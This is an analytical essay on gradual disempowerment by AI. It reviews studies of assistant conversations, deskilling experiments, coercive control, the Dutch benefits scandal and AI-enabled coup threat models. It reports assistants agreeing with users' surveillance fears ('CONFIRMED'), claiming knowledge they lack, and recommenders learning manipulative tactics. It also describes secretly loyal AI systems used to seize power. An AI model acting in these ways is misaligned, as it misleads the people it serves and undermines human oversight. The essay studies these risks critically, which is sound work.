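- Value judgment distortion potential is severe when a user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant.
- Action distortion potential is severe when a user hands over many decisions in several parts of life.

Sharma and colleagues also rated four "amplifying factors", which don't count as disempowerment but might make it more likely. These are emotional attachment to the assistant, dependence on it for daily life, treating it as an authority, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

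The researchers randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, discarded those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical requests. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the remaining 110,233 on all seven scales. Software grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading private messages.

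Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use.

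When the assistant distorted reality, it usually did so by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, or by claiming to know things it couldn't, such as what an ex-partner was thinking. It seldom did so by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, users described being followed or watched, the assistant replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built further suspicions on the reply.

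Handing over actions was more common than either of the other problems. The summaries of moderate or severe action distortion potential cover 13,172 conversations, compared with 7,883 for value judgments and 7,200 for reality. Users typically asked what to write to a partner or relative and accepted the assistant's text unchanged. This resembles the retired woman's habit of letting her assistant answer her niece, but she delegated her messages because they were routine, while many of these users did so because the messages mattered to them.

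The study also looked for signs that potential disempowerment had become actual. Signs of actual reality distortion, such as a user acting on a false belief that the assistant had supported, appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Signs of actual action distortion appeared in 0.018%. Some of these users had sent a message the assistant wrote and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues found no actual distortion of value judgments in this sample. They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

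### How far to trust the ratings

To check Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare. Opus chose the same level as the person 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because on a four-level scale, a rater who always answered "mild" would come within one level of every correct answer except "severe".

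Fifty conversations are also too few to check such a low rate. A rate of 0.076% corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly given the severe label to 1% of the 110,233 conversations it rated, it would have produced almost as many severe cases, about 1,100. Checking fifty conversations can't rule out a 1% error rate.

Other errors would make the rates too low. In a separate test on 5,000 conversations, the small model discarded about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. Sharma and colleagues caution that their results give a broad picture of how people use the assistant rather than precise estimates. The differences between topics are probably more reliable than the rates, since an error would have to affect conversations about relationships much more than those about software to produce the whole gap.

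### Rising rates and satisfied users

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a different sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025.

The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued over several months, and a change caused only by the new models should have appeared as soon as people began using them. Users also talked more about high-risk topics as the year went on, but this can't fully explain the rise either, because the rate rose within those topics too.

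The kind of user who leaves feedback may also have changed, or users may have become more willing to mention personal troubles. Better models alone could even produce a rise. Suppose that 100 people leave feedback in a month, 50 of them because the assistant failed at a simple task and five after a conversation with disempowerment potential. If a new model eliminates 40 of the failures, the same five conversations make up about 8% of the feedback instead of 5%. The study can't separate these explanations, so the trend is weak evidence that AI is disempowering more people than before.

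Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for users to lose control over their decisions, and to those with signs that they had actually adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average when there were signs that their actions had actually been distorted, because users often realised they had sent something they didn't mean. People can therefore notice a message that doesn't sound like them more easily than a false belief.

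Companies that train assistants on user approval may therefore reward answers that disempower people. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that scores answers during training by how much people are expected to like them. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers and selected the answers that the preference model scored highest. The share of disempowering answers hardly changed. Training of this kind may not make disempowering answers more common, but it doesn't reliably reduce them.

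### What single conversations leave out

The study counts conversations, so it doesn't show how many people the problem affects. Suppose everyone has five conversations a day. If severe reality distortion potential occurs at random in 0.076% of conversations, about 75% of users would have at least one such conversation within a year. If it instead occurs in every conversation some users have and in none of anyone else's, it would affect about one user in 1,300. The published rate is therefore consistent with both a small risk for nearly everyone and a grave problem for a few.

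The method also can't follow one person over time. Someone who asks for 40 decisions in one long conversation would probably be rated high for action distortion potential, while someone who delegates just as much but opens a new conversation for each decision might never be rated above mild. Gradual loss of control is likely to look like the second case, which the method is least able to detect.

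Even a complete record of her conversations would not show what options she had. By the study's definition, a prisoner can be empowered within his situation if he understands it accurately and acts on his own values. This definition is reasonable for judging whether an assistant has misled someone, but it leaves out how limited the person's options are. The retired woman knows what her bills are and wants them paid, so the assistant that pays them would be rated "none". Her shortlists would probably pass too, as long as the assistant described the three policies correctly. She might score for dependence, but the study treats dependence as an amplifying factor.

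Sharma and colleagues recognise this difference. They describe the loss that Kulveit and colleagues predict as more permanent and structural, and they leave the narrowing of people's available actions to future research. They do suggest how the two could be connected. Someone who acts on a false belief may leave a job or end a friendship, and end up in circumstances she would not have chosen. If this happens repeatedly, situational disempowerment could leave her with fewer options. We cannot tell how often it does so from a sample of separate conversations.

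### What happens when the help goes away

Experiments can show whether AI changes what people can do, because researchers assign it at random. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans online for three short trials. In each trial, one group worked through a series of problems with a GPT-5 assistant in a sidebar, and a control group worked without it. The researchers then removed the assistant and gave both groups the same three final problems.

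The assistant already had the answers, so participants could get one by typing a single word. They could also skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on how many they got right, so Liu and colleagues interpret skipping as a lack of persistence. The table shows the results on the final three problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI help |
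|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-percentage-point gap in the first trial is the most striking result and the least reliable. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People in the AI group who were bad at fractions could meet the second requirement by copying the assistant's answers, but those in the control group could not. As a result, the exclusions removed only six of 191 people from the AI group but 43 of 163 from the control group. This removed many of the control group's weakest members and raised its average.

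The improved trial avoided this by testing everyone on three easy fractions before the assistant appeared, and excluded about 12% of each group. The gap fell to six points, or about a fifth of a problem out of three. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. AI help still reduced performance, but this trial suggests a much smaller effect than the first one did.

How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the improved trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as the control group. The few who never used the assistant solved 89%. All three groups had done about equally well on the easy fractions at the start. But people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may simply have cared less about the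 task.

The trials also don't clearly show that anyone lost a skill. The control group had just solved 11 problems by hand, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers, so practice may explain why the control group did better at the end. Those who asked for answers scored lower at the end than on the easy fractions, but the final problems were harder. Missing a chance to learn is a problem for a student, but it is different from losing an existing ability.

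Liu and colleagues propose that quick answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that working alone feels harder. Each use of AI would then make the next more attractive. They present their results as evidence of gradual disempowerment in individuals. Sessions of about 15 minutes don't support a claim that strong, since the researchers tested people immediately and don't know whether the effect lasts even a few hours. They acknowledge this limit and call for experiments over many sessions.

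### Four weeks of judging the news

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for longer and tested a skill closer to everyday decisions. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether pairs of headlines and images were real or fake. In each session, they judged some items alone, discussed those items with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and then judged new items alone.

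The chatbot raised participants' accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items they discussed with it. But on the new items that followed, they were 15.3 points less accurate in the last session than in the first. Almost all of the decline came from failing to recognise fake items.

Rani and colleagues found that participants' accuracy at spotting fake news without AI fell by 15.3 points on items they judged just after talking to the chatbot. On items they judged at the start of each session, before using it, accuracy fell by 6.8 points, which could have been chance. The researchers suggest that people recovered between sessions, and that short-term dependence or tiredness explains part of the larger fall. Conner-Simons's *Your brain on AI*, an article from the MIT Media Lab, where the researchers work, overstates the finding by reporting that participants became 15% worse at spotting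 fake news without AI than they had been before.

Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there is no way to know how people without it would have done after three sessions of judging headlines. They might have become bored and got worse too. In addition, 28 of the 105 people who began dropped out, and the researchers excluded another ten for failing attention checks. The study is fairly good evidence that talking to a persuasive chatbot doesn't teach people to detect fake news, but much weaker evidence that it makes them worse at it.

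Still, according to Conner-Simons, about a quarter of the participants felt they were getting better at the task. If people can't tell whether they are gaining or losing a skill, they can't easily decide when to stop relying on an assistant.

### Whether lost skill is lost control

Researchers disagree about whether any of this would count as losing control. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill is not necessarily disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still get where she wants to go with satellite navigation. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only when they need it to see the world accurately, know what they value or act on those values.

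The trials of Liu and colleagues show why this argument has some force. Let a be the share of problems a person solves with AI, u the share she solves alone after coming to rely on it, and v the share she would solve alone if she had never used it. If the AI is available for a fraction p of the problems, she solves

pa + (1 − p)u

of them overall. This is greater than v when p > (v − u)/(a − u). Suppose she solves 95% with AI. With the figures from the improved fractions trial, u is 71% and v is 77%, so she is better off with AI if it is available more than a quarter of the time. With the reading figures, it must be available more than about 68% of the time. By Chin and colleagues' definition of control, as reliably achieving one's goals, a person can lose skill and gain control.

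But using an average means treating all the problems as equally important and assuming that the AI fails at random. In practice, it may fail on unusual problems, as Klarna's did, or during an emergency that affects everyone at once, which are the times when a person most needs to manage alone.

Losing skill also weakens a user's bargaining position with the assistant's supplier. If she can solve 77% of the problems herself, she has reason to drop an assistant that gets fewer than 77% right. Once her own ability has fallen to 71%, she can still leave, but she will put up with a worse assistant or a higher price before she does.

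Liu and colleagues raise a different objection, that losing one skill can prevent a person from learning others. A child who leaves fractions to a calculator and never learns them will struggle to learn algebra. This is a serious concern for students, but it matters less for a retired woman who used to compare insurance policies and stopped.

Some skills fall within the exception that Sharma and colleagues allow. Telling real news from fake is part of seeing the world accurately, so a lasting decline in this ability would be disempowering even by their definition. Much the same applies to any skill a person needs to notice the assistant's mistakes. Unlike a driver who can see that her navigation device has led her into a field, someone who has lost the ability to judge the news can't easily see that her chatbot is wrong about it.

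*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) cites a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues. After several months of routine work with AI, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in a smaller share of the procedures they did without it. Because the study was observational, a change in patients or workload could also have contributed. If AI caused the decline, the doctors lost some control over their unassisted work. The hospital may still control whether adenomas are found, provided that the AI is always available and finds enough of them. But if the system goes down during a patient's procedure, the doctor would be less likely to find an adenoma than before AI was introduced.

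*The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* argues that people surrender autonomy a little at a time, and that doing so uses up the mental capacity they would need to take it back. If this is right, losing skill is part of how people lose control, not just a side effect. This is a theory, and testing it would require measuring how hard people find it to resume a task after relying on AI for different lengths of time.

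Although their terms differ, both sides would accept that a lost skill matters if the person needs it when the AI is absent or wrong. They disagree about how often that will happen, which depends partly on how reliable the AI and its supplier are. Skill tests alone can't settle this, because it also depends on what else the person could do, such as ask a neighbour, pay a professional or switch to another assistant.

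### People who say they have gained control

Many users think AI has given them more choices. The people interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) described five kinds of gains, and most reported more than one. A participant in Singapore said AI had improved her communication at work, which advanced her career and gave her more money and freedom. Others valued AI's help in thinking clearly when they were upset.

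These reports describe how people feel, and such feelings can be wrong, as they were for the participants who thought they were getting better at spotting fake news. But a new job or a higher income really does give someone more options, which tests of fractions would not measure. The same person may become worse at writing emails alone and better able to choose where she works. Researchers who measured only the loss would draw the wrong conclusion about her control over her life.

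### Studies that follow people for longer

A few researchers have followed AI users for weeks or months. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) builds on a trial that assigned people to use AI for social and emotional purposes for five weeks. They became more attached to it and found it more empathetic, but they didn't report becoming more dependent. For the follow-up, researchers contacted the same people about a year later to find out what predicts problematic use, including their earlier reasons for using AI. This can help identify who is at risk, but it doesn't measure whether anyone has fewer options than before.

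*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes a study in which people talked over time with an AI companion called Day. The researchers wanted to know who participants felt was steering the conversation, and how this impression changed after participants learned how Day worked. The study concerns people's sense of control, which can differ from the control they have. Someone may feel that a chatbot is steering her even though she could stop at any moment, or feel free even though it shows her only three policies.

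Benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems, leave out the user. Sharma and colleagues mention HumanAgencyBench, which Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025 to measure how often assistants behave in ways that support human agency. A test like this can show that one assistant is more likely than another to make decisions for people. Whether people then have fewer options depends on what they do next and what alternatives they have, which the test doesn't measure.

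*Long-term Measurements* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Randomised trials can identify causes, but they usually last only weeks, participants drop out, and people behave differently when they know someone is watching. Field studies can follow whole populations for years but can't establish what caused a change. Simulated users produce plenty of data, but their behaviour tends to drift as a simulation goes on, and they have no real affairs to lose track of, such as who supplies their gas.

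### A study that would test narrowing directly

A direct test would track real people's options over a year or two. Researchers could recruit adults who don't yet use an AI assistant for household matters and randomly give half of them an ordinary commercial assistant. The other half would receive something of equal value and carry on as before. Some of this second group would probably start using an assistant anyway, so the researchers should compare people by the group they were assigned to.

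Every six months, the researchers would count how many of the suitable home-insurance policies on the market each participant could find without the assistant, and check whether she could switch to one. They would also test whether she could tell good policies from bad ones in a new set. Together, these results would show whether she had lost options or only the skill or knowledge to use them.

The timing of the loss is as important as its size. Suppose people in the control group find 12 suitable policies throughout the study. If people with the assistant find nine after six months and still find nine after two years, they have made a single adjustment to a new tool. If they find 11, then nine, then seven, then five, their options keep narrowing. The trials so far have been too short for researchers to tell these patterns apart.

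After a year, the researchers could also choose some of the assistant's users, again at random, and take it away from them for a month. If these people were managing as well as the control group by the end of the month, the loss of control would be easy to reverse. If they still couldn't find or change their policies, that would be evidence that one person can get stuck as the retired woman did.

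Such a study would need to be large. As a rule of thumb, a trial with two equal groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations if each group contains 16/d² people. The effect on solving fractions in the improved trial was about 0.2 standard deviations, so detecting an effect of that size would take 400 people in each group. Rani and colleagues kept 64% of the people they recruited. With the same losses, a new study would have to recruit about 625 people for each group, and over two years it would probably lose a larger share.

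The tests could also hide the effect they are meant to find. A person who has to look for insurance every six months keeps practising a task she would otherwise have given up. To allow for this, the researchers could test some participants only at the beginning and the end. If these people did worse than those who took every test, it would suggest that an occasional search is enough to preserve the skill.

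## Whether the narrowing needs a controller who wants it

A study showing that people's options narrowed would not show whether anyone wanted them to. If narrowing always requires a person or group who wants it, small cases can help us anticipate people seizing power, but we would learn little from them about the outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which humans lose control without anyone coordinating it.

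Two well-documented cases differ in whether anyone wanted the narrowing. In coercive control, one person deliberately restricts the life of a partner or relative. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, thousands of families lost one way out of trouble after another, although no official had set out to ruin them.

### A partner who wants control

The American sociologist Evan Stark made the term "coercive control" widely known with his 2007 book *Coercive Control*. He thought police and courts were wrong to measure abuse by counting assaults and grading each one by the injury it caused. Many abused women had no serious injuries, but their partners decided whom they saw, what they wore and how they spent money. Stark called this a crime against liberty and compared it to kidnapping.

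Isolation cuts a woman off from people who might help her or contradict her partner. Monitoring lets him check whether she is obeying his rules, which may even cover how long she takes at the shops. If she depends on him for money or transport, she risks losing it when she disobeys. Leeds City Council's examples include limiting someone's access to friends and finances, and tracking them through a phone app. Stark argued that such tactics work partly because of inequality outside the home, since a woman who earns less than her partner is easier to make dependent.

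Coercive control has been a crime in England and Wales since section 76 of the *Serious Crime Act 2015* came into force. The offender must repeatedly or continuously control or coerce a partner, former partner or relative. The behaviour must have a serious effect, which means the victim either fears violence on at least two occasions or suffers serious alarm or distress that substantially harms their daily life. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

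Prosecutors don't have to prove that the offender wanted control, but they do have to prove that he knew his behaviour would have a serious effect, or that a reasonable person with the same information would have known. *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour* (Hertfordshire Safeguarding Adults Practice Guidance, 2025) describes an "intentional pattern" that serves to exercise power over someone. This fits the typical case, but the legal test is wider. A man who keeps his wife indoors because he sincerely fears for her safety may be guilty. He has a defence if he believed he was acting in her best interests and his behaviour was reasonable, as hiding the car keys from a wife with dementia might be. He loses this defence if he made her fear violence.

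The offence would not cover the retired woman's household assistant, because its manufacturer is neither her partner nor her relative. The offence also requires alarm or distress, so it can't protect people who, like her, feel none because they don't notice the loss.

### Why single incidents hide the pattern

Suppose a woman could leave her partner by staying with her sister, renting a room with her wages, or phoning a friend who would collect her. In spring, he provokes a quarrel that ends her contact with her sister. In summer, he persuades her to have her wages paid into his account. In autumn, he takes her phone.

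She could still have left after the quarrel and after she gave up her wages. If we judge each incident by whether it stopped her from leaving, only the loss of the phone did any harm. But if he had taken the phone first and provoked the quarrel last, the quarrel would have trapped her. A police officer who hears about only one of these events can't tell how much it matters.

The authorities have adapted to this problem. An earlier version of the Home Office's *Controlling or coercive behaviour statutory guidance* says that courts may look for a pattern over time, not just one or two isolated incidents. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Controlling or Coercive Behaviour in an Intimate or Family Relationship* tells prosecutors to put all the relevant evidence before the court, if necessary by revisiting allegations that nobody pursued at the time. Researchers who rate AI conversations one by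 one face the same problem.

### Control through household devices

Some abusers now abuse people through phone-controlled devices such as locks, cameras and thermostats. For *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), a New York Times article, Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims, lawyers and shelter workers. One woman's air conditioner switched off without her touching it, and the code for another woman's front door changed every day. Usually one partner had installed the devices and knew how they worked, and he could keep using them after he moved out.

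This rarely takes much technical skill. *A Stalker's Paradise* (Freed, Palmer and colleagues, 2018) is based on what 89 victims and professionals said, mostly about phones and online accounts. Many abusers simply logged in and used the ordinary menus, so the system treated them as legitimate users. Similarly, a lock controlled by whoever holds the main account can shut the other resident out while working as designed.

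These studies describe people who sought help or who work with victims, so they don't show how common such abuse is. They do show that the narrowing depends on both a man's wish to control his wife and an account that outranks hers. Most couples who own a smart lock never use it this way, so the lock alone doesn't explain the abuse. But a man who wanted to control his wife from another city would find it much harder if they could both see and reverse every change to the settings.

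### A benefits office that ruined families

Parents in the Netherlands receive childcare benefit in advance and must later show what they spent. In 2013, reports that Bulgarian gangs had been claiming Dutch benefits angered the public, and politicians demanded tougher checks. In the same year, the tax office, which pays the benefit, began using a self-learning risk classification model to score applications by how likely they were to be wrong. Staff then checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

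The Dutch Data Protection Authority reported in 2020 that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant was a Dutch national, and found this use unlawful and discriminatory. The model therefore unfairly influenced who faced a check, but it did not determine how much they would owe.

That depended on how officials and judges read the law. Parents had to pay part of the cost, and those who couldn't prove they had paid their full share lost the entire benefit for the year. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this reading for years. It reversed its position in October 2019, and two years later its judges acknowledged that they had kept to the strict reading for too long.

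An invented example shows how harsh the rule was. A family's childcare costs €10,000 a year, of which the state pays 90%. The parents owe the other €1,000 but can prove they paid only €800 of it. A proportionate rule would grant them 90% of the documented €9,800, which is €8,820, so they would repay €180. The all-or-nothing rule would make them repay the full €9,000, 50 times as much.

We can also separate the model's effect from the rule's. Suppose that 2% of families face a check without the model, that it raises this to 6% for foreign nationals, and that one check in five finds a shortfall like this one. A foreign family's average loss per year is then:

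| | Proportionate rule | All-or-nothing rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the model** | €0.72 | €36 |
| **With the model** | €2.16 | €108 |

In this example, the model triples the expected loss and the rule multiplies it by 50. A fairer model would have spread the checks more evenly, but any family caught with a shortfall would still have owed €9,000.

Many families also came under suspicion without the model. A special team investigated childminding agencies that it suspected of helping parents to cheat, and the tax office stopped payments to an agency's clients as a group. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of more than 200 families who had used one agency in Eindhoven.

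The families lost their options one after another. When the benefit stopped, parents had to pay the full price of childcare or give up the place, and without childcare some could not keep their jobs. Then the office demanded several years of benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros, and withheld other benefits to recover it. Parents who needed time to repay could normally ask for a plan based on their income, but the office refused this to anyone it had labelled as acting with intent or gross negligence, and it often applied the label without good grounds. Objections could take years, and judges who followed the Council of State upheld the debts. Like the woman who lost her sister, her wages and her phone, a family could have survived losing any one of these protections much more easily than losing all of them.

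A lawyer for some of the parents, journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws, and two persistent members of parliament gradually exposed the harm. A parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. The committee blamed the tax office, ministers, parliament and the courts. The harm did not require any of them to want poor families to lose their homes. Politicians wanted less fraud, officials wanted to recover public money, and judges wanted to apply the law consistently.

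But ignorance doesn't excuse everyone for the whole period. In March 2017, a senior lawyer at the tax office wrote in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. From then on, some people knew about the harm and let it continue. Section 76's standard of what someone knew or ought to have known describes their position better than a choice between intent and accident.

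### Coercion and manipulation

An abuser can restrict what his partner is able to do, or he can influence how she decides. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) offers a way to separate these. It builds on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges people's freedom by what they are really able to do and be. A person's option set depends on her resources, her abilities and the society she lives in. Someone who owns books but can't see may be as unable to spend her evenings reading as someone who can read but lives far from a library.

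Coercion is when one person, without any right to, uses force or threats to make another choose from a smaller set of options. Suppose a woman can visit her sister or stay at home, and can keep her car or give it up, which makes four combinations. Her partner then threatens to take the car if she visits. Three combinations remain, so her empowerment falls only from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58, but she has lost the one she wanted, which was to visit her sister and keep the car.

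London and Heidari's test detects this better than counting options does. They hold that an interaction is permissible only if, for each of the best lives someone could have had before it, she can still have one at least as good by her own considered values. An interaction can remove many options and still pass, as long as those options are unimportant. The threat about the car fails the test because no remaining combination is as good for her as visiting her sister and keeping the car.

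Now suppose her partner makes no threat but falsely tells her that her sister mocks her behind her back. All four combinations remain, but she stays at home because she no longer wants to go. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coercion from manipulation by their effect on the victim's judgment. Coercion leaves it intact, since she rationally picks the only acceptable option left, whereas manipulation interferes with it, usually without her knowledge. Deception is a special case of manipulation.

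The line is less clear when someone hides an option. London and Heidari count information as a resource, so a partner who deletes the sister's invitation has also reduced what the woman can do. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could coerce the people who rely on it if it leaves out results. But they also say that influence counts as coercion only if the person is aware of it, and these users would not be. The retired woman's shortlists are ambiguous in the same way, because they hide policies she could still buy.

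By these definitions, the Dutch families were not manipulated, because they understood that they were being ruined. Coercion doesn't quite fit either, because the tax office was not threatening them to make them choose anything in particular, and until 2019 the courts agreed that it had a right to the money. Their options still shrank as much as those of many victims of coercion or manipulation, so options can narrow without either.

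AI systems make the question of intent harder, because a system can learn to influence people even if its designers never intended or foresaw it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that maximises the time people spend watching. It might learn to start them on long video series, because people who have watched six episodes feel they should finish.

Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. One test for such planning, which they take from Kenton and colleagues, is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts.

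The same test can be applied to people and institutions. If a woman deletes her partner's tracking app, he may start checking the mileage on her car. By contrast, there is no sign that officials looked for another rule that would produce the same debts after the Council of State rejected the all-or-nothing rule. A recommender falls in between, because engineers who block long series may find after the next round of training that it has learned some other way to keep people watching. Prevention depends on whether the narrowing resumes by another route after someone blocks the first, and this can happen without anyone wanting it. If a law required human reviewers, the two insurers would probably hire people to approve claims without reading them, because competition would still reward speed.

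### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that people might lose if AI systems gained a great deal of power:

- Domination means that someone has illegitimate power over others, and so can make them do what they otherwise would not.
- Incapacitation means that people lose the ability to build good daily lives, with food, shelter, friends and work that means something to them.
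- Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Having power over people is not always domination. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but the players agree to this and benefit from it. Power to do things differs from power over people because one person can gain it without anyone else losing any. A researcher who cures a cancer may become rich while her patients also become able to do more. Bales therefore rejects the simple argument that if AI systems gain power, people must lose it. People lose out if the systems gain power over them, take resources they need, or change the world in ways that make it harder to live in.

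A victim of coercive control is both dominated and incapacitated. The Dutch families were clearly incapacitated, but whether the tax office dominated them depends on the definition of domination. Bales mostly leaves open what makes power illegitimate, but he suggests that one factor is whether its holder can use it without responding to the interests of those affected. The tax office could do this for years. London and Heidari instead describe domination as a relationship in which one agent gets another to choose what the first agent wants. No official wanted the parents to choose bankruptcy, so it is hard to say whose wishes the parents were serving.

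Neither case involves disenfranchisement. The families could still vote, parliament eventually took up their cause, and people made all the decisions that mattered. This is a serious gap if the aim is to model gradual disempowerment, because the relative form of gradual disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable, may involve disenfranchisement with hardly any incapacitation. The Dutch case is almost the reverse, with incapacitation but no disenfranchisement. It resembles gradual disempowerment in that many defensible decisions led to the harm, but it differs in what people lost.

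Power concentration would not disenfranchise humanity in Bales's sense either, because a dictator is human. But the dictator could still dominate almost everyone. The case with a controller who wants the narrowing therefore fits its large-scale counterpart more closely than the Dutch case does.

Bales focuses on AI systems that seek power. He mentions that many systems with narrow goals might together incapacitate or disenfranchise people even if none of them aimed to, but he sets this possibility aside because it would need separate treatment.

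### When a small group controls the systems

Davidson has doubts about gradual disempowerment, partly because he fears power concentration more. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which he wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the fact that seizing a country has always required the cooperation of many people. The hardliners' coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 collapsed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament in Moscow. If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, a small group, or even one person, could seize power without that cooperation.

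Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make it easier for a person or small group to seize power. AI systems could be openly loyal to a single leader, such as a president who replaces civil servants with systems that obey only him. They could also be secretly loyal, for example if the head of an AI company builds in an allegiance that remains when the army buys its systems. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems, and so to better strategy, weapons and cyberattacks than anyone else. With these advantages, a group might turn a country's automated forces against its government or build a force of its own. A leader already in office might instead remove the limits on his power one by one.

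The smart lock is a useful small case. It works for everyone in the house until the holder of the main account decides otherwise. A military system with a secret loyalty would be similar, because the soldiers who used it every day would have no reason to suspect that someone else could override them. In both cases, a researcher could test the proposed cause by changing who has the final say and checking whether the control disappears.

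Several features of coercive control could recur. The man who received his partner's wages made his partner dependent on him, and a group that runs the payment system can do the same to its opponents. London and Heidari describe a milder version, in which firms that control essential services extract concessions by threatening exclusion. If most jobs are advertised on one platform, its owner can demand more personal information from job seekers. Isolation is also possible if the same systems carry people's messages.

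An abuser can closely watch one person at home, but governments have so far needed an enormous staff to watch millions. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees and nearly twice as many informers, in a country of some 16 million. That was roughly one watcher for every 60 people, and any watcher could become careless or change sides. AI could read and summarise what people write at a small fraction of the cost, which would remove one of the main reasons why a household is a poor model of a state.

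The resemblance fails in other respects. A woman who escapes her partner can go to the police, who don't work for him, while people living under a successful coup have no such authority to turn to inside the country. Abusers also usually want something from their victims, such as housework, sex or obedience for its own sake. Rulers have mostly needed work and taxes from their subjects, and have feared their anger. Bales argues that an AI system has reason to seek power over people only while they are useful or dangerous to it, and the same may hold for people who own such systems. With machines to do the work and guard them, the owners might have little reason to regulate anyone's daily life. They might ignore the population, which could do little harm or could kill people, depending on who controlled the food.

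A coup could also succeed without the slow narrowing that makes coercive control hard to see, for example if troops took over a capital overnight. The small case is therefore a better model of how a group would prepare for a coup and keep power afterwards than of the seizure itself.

### What a culprit changes

A controller who wants control has a reason to hide it from the start. The abuser tells the neighbours that his wife is unwell, and the head of an AI company would hide a secret loyalty from the army. Investigators can look for this concealment, and if they prove it, they have someone to stop.

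Without a controller, much of the evidence may be public. The Dutch courts published their judgments, so anyone who looked could have learned about the all-or-nothing rule. Few people connected the rule with the group investigations and the refused payment plans, because each was a different official's job. Officials did conceal information later. Parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages with most of the text blacked out, and parliament repeatedly got incomplete answers. But people may hide a harm they never wanted because they fear blame, so concealment alone doesn't prove there was a plan.

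Mistaking one kind of case for the other can make things worse. If a woman's partner controls her deliberately, a counsellor who treats the problem as poor communication may lead her to reveal her plans to him. If a few people were gathering power in a country, letting them design the audits would be a similar mistake. The opposite mistake is to look for someone in deliberate control when there is no such person. Dutch ministers resigned, but their resignations did not cancel anyone's debt. That took a new interpretation of the law and a compensation scheme, which was still processing claims years later.

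The remedies for coercive control only partly apply to a coup carried out with AI. Arresting the culprit requires someone stronger, and there would be no one stronger after a successful coup, so protection has to come earlier. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, that independent experts test for secret loyalties, and that several parties have access to the most capable systems. These measures resemble a smart lock that shows every resident who changed the code and lets no one lock the others out. A refuge for abused women also gives them money, a room and people to talk to, so that they no longer depend on the abuser. A country could similarly reduce its dependence by keeping a second payment system, or armed forces that can operate without one company's software.

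The Dutch remedies suit a gradual loss better. Proportionate penalties would limit the damage from any single error. Letting officials depart from a rule when its result was absurd would have helped many parents, and so would a duty to review all of a family's debts and lost benefits together. But these measures rely on people who can understand the system and have the authority to change it. The journalists, the lawyer and the members of parliament did not need the tax office's model to do their work. If such people came to depend on the same AI systems as the offices they checked, these measures would be much less effective. Changing a rule also achieves little when competition would bring it back.

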